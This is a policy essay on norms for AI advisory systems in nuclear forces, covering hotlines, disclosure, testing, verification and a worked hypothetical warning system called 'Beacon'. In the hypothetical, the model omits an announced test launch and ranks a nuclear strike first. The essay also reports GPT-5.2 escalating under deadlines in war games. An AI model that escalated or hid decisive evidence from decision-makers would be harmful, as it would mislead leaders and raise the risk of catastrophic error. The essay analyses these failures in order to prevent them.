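Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states should tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising. States could also publish their policies on AI in nuclear forces and set up hotlines for AI incidents. Su and colleagues think a hotline could be particularly useful for India and Pakistan, where faked videos and disinformation spread during the two countries' conflict in May 2025. The two governments could use it to establish that a video of a missile launch was fake before either side changed its alert level.

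Exchanges would mainly prevent the worst-case guesses that secrecy encourages. Participants in the Pugwash workshop also favoured more openness about which functions use AI. A government could disclose this without revealing the software.

Official talks may be too formal for technical detail. Saltini recommends that governments discuss human control and overreliance on automation, while experts outside government, with input from AI companies, discuss testing and oversight. Su and colleagues point out that choosing a forum is difficult, because meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers leave out the other four nuclear-armed states, and relations are too poor to set up a new forum. They expect more from existing bilateral talks and informal groups.

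### Who could check, and why states might comply

| Norm | Who could check at home | What a rival could see | Reason to comply | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out the riskiest uses | Auditors with access to the system | Almost nothing | The models are unproven for these tasks | A rival may be using them |
| Independent evidence | Engineers, by running an exercise without the AI | Radars and satellites, but not the software behind them | It reduces the danger from false alarms | Extra sensors and trained staff are expensive |
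| Disclosure to leaders | Reviewers who trace a briefing back to its sources | Nothing | Leaders benefit from knowing what they are reading | Labels may make an agency's work look weaker |
| Testing | A regulator or separate test team | Only the results a state shares | Failures are cheaper in tests than in crises | Tests delay new versions |
| Time to deliberate | Officials who observe exercises | Some signs of how fast forces could launch | Leaders can wait for better evidence | A state could lose vulnerable missiles |
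| Records | Inspectors and legislators | Nothing | Staff can learn from near misses | Records can leak or lead to blame |
| Exchanges with rivals | Officials who compare statements with practice | What the other side says, but not whether it is true | Each side can correct the other's worst guesses | Details could help an attacker |

Rivals can see very little, so each state would have to do most of the checking itself. One existing method is the fail-safe review, in which a state examines its nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. The United States conducted one in 2022, and the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail-safe meeting summaries and related documents* lists meetings on the idea for China, France, India, Pakistan and Britain. Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover failures of AI models. A state can run a review without showing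 a rival anything, but a secret review does little to reassure the rival.

States also have a legal reason to comply. Deeks thinks a state that uses force because of an AI error has probably broken international law, unless its mistake was honest and reasonable or it had another recognised excuse. Test results and records would help a government show that its mistake was reasonable. This probably wouldn't influence a president during an alarm, but it might influence the lawyers and officials who approve the system years earlier.

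### Applying the norms to one system

Suppose a country called Norland buys a system called Beacon for its warning centre. One program combines satellite, radar and intelligence data. A language model then writes a three-sentence summary, estimates the probability of an attack and ranks five responses, from a phone call to a nuclear strike. The supplier updates Beacon every week.

One night Estria test-fires a missile, having announced the test a week earlier. The announcement is in Beacon's intelligence data, but the summary leaves it out. Beacon puts the probability of an attack at 85% and ranks a strike on Estria's missile bases first.

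The prohibition changes the design most, removing Beacon's probability estimate and its ranking. Staff prepare the responses in advance, and the screen lists them in a fixed order, always including the option to wait for confirmation. The independent evidence rule adds a second display, which takes data directly from the radar and runs on separate software. This display shows the missile heading out to sea.

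The disclosure rule requires the summary to be labeled as machine-written and to list the reports the model didn't use. The test announcement is on that list, so an officer has a chance to notice it. If the list contained 400 reports, the officer would probably miss it, so designers would also need to put any recent launch notices at the top.

To make testing possible, Norland changes its contract with the supplier to stop the weekly updates. It builds a test set of 300 simulated alarms, each with a launch notice somewhere in the data. If the summary mentions the notice in all 300 cases, engineers can be about 95% confident that it would omit fewer than 1% of such notices in similar cases. They repeat the test after every change to the model or its instructions. They still can't be sure that a real crisis would resemble the simulations.

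The other norms have less effect on the screen. Keeping records requires storage and a log of every query. The time rule mostly changes the president's procedures. Designers might also avoid telling the model how many minutes remain, because GPT-5.2 escalated more in Payne's games when there were deadlines. For Norland to tell Estria truthfully that Beacon can't launch anything, engineers have to keep Beacon physically separate from the launch network.

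The redesigned Beacon has a summary with sources, a separate radar display and a plain list of options. It would be less impressive in a sales demonstration, so a purchasing office might well prefer the original.

### Do unverifiable rules bind only the honest?

If nobody can check whether governments follow a rule, one that does may give its rival an advantage. Saltini and Pan accept that rules for particular AI technologies would be extremely hard to verify, which is one reason they prefer broad safety goals. But a rival would also find it hard to check whether a government is meeting a safety goal. Past nuclear restraints suggest that verification matters more for some promises than for others.

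A pledge that a human will make the final decision requires little of the countries that make it, much like the 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other. That agreement was easy to make because it required so little. Neither country could verify that the other had complied, and crews could restore the targets within minutes.

Larger restraints are possible without verification. In 1991 and 1992, American, Soviet and Russian leaders announced parallel withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections. Both sides withdrew thousands, partly because they wanted to be rid of them as the Soviet Union collapsed. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises, and the dispute was hard to settle without inspections.

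The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 needs no inspectors, because each side knows whether the other has answered. But a government can choose not to answer, and an AI incident line could fail for the same reason. In February 2023, according to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

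Su and colleagues also recommend learning from agreements on behaviour, such as the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. A captain could see when another ship came dangerously close, which made that agreement easier to monitor than rules on AI advice would be, since states can't observe their rivals' briefings. Rules on AI-enabled patrols near a rival's submarines might work similarly to the 1972 agreement.

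Most norms for strategic AI don't depend on trusting a rival. Norland is safer with an independent radar display even if Estria has none, and its president is better informed by a labelled summary whatever Estria's president reads. Trust matters more when following a norm means giving up a military capability. A state that stopped using AI to find a rival's missiles before launch, for example, couldn't tell whether the rival had done the same. Agreements to limit such uses would probably need a form of verification that nobody has yet worked out.

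### Lost advantages and harmless software

Even a norm that protects the state that follows it has drawbacks. Testing delays improvements, and a separate channel needs people who could be doing other work. Saltini warns that fear of falling behind could push states to adopt systems before anyone has shown they are reliable. Saltini and Pan add that a state that feels weaker may accept more risk to make decisions faster. Su and colleagues therefore consider blanket prohibitions unlikely.

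The advantage of speed is often smaller than it appears, however. A faster summary helps only if it is right or if someone has time to check it. Deeks recommends that states hesitate to replace people with machines that aren't more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. That standard would allow a classifier shown to reduce false alarms, but not a model that was merely faster at guessing what a rival intended.

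Rules can also be too broad. Shanahan wants leaders to examine AI risks in conventional platforms, sensors, intelligence systems and computer networks as well as in nuclear command. He is right that any of these could shape a leader's view of a crisis. But a rule that imposed the full testing required for nuclear systems on all of them would cover translation software, spam filters and spelling checkers, and staff would be tempted to ignore it or use unapproved tools.

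Duties could increase the closer an AI output gets to the decision. Everyone would label machine-written text, which takes little effort. A model that contributed to assessments for senior leaders would need testing and records, and prohibitions would apply only to a few uses during a warning of attack. This is an incomplete solution because a routine summary can become important later, but its label would let someone trace its origin and check it then.

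Some states without nuclear weapons object to setting any rules for using AI in nuclear decisions because such rules might make the weapons seem legitimate. Saltini's 2025 brief cites confidential US government sources who said this concern led the United States to remove a sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons from its 2023 Political Declaration. The 2024 REAIM summit text kept a similar sentence by adding that it was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". Drafters of norms on AI advice could add the same words.
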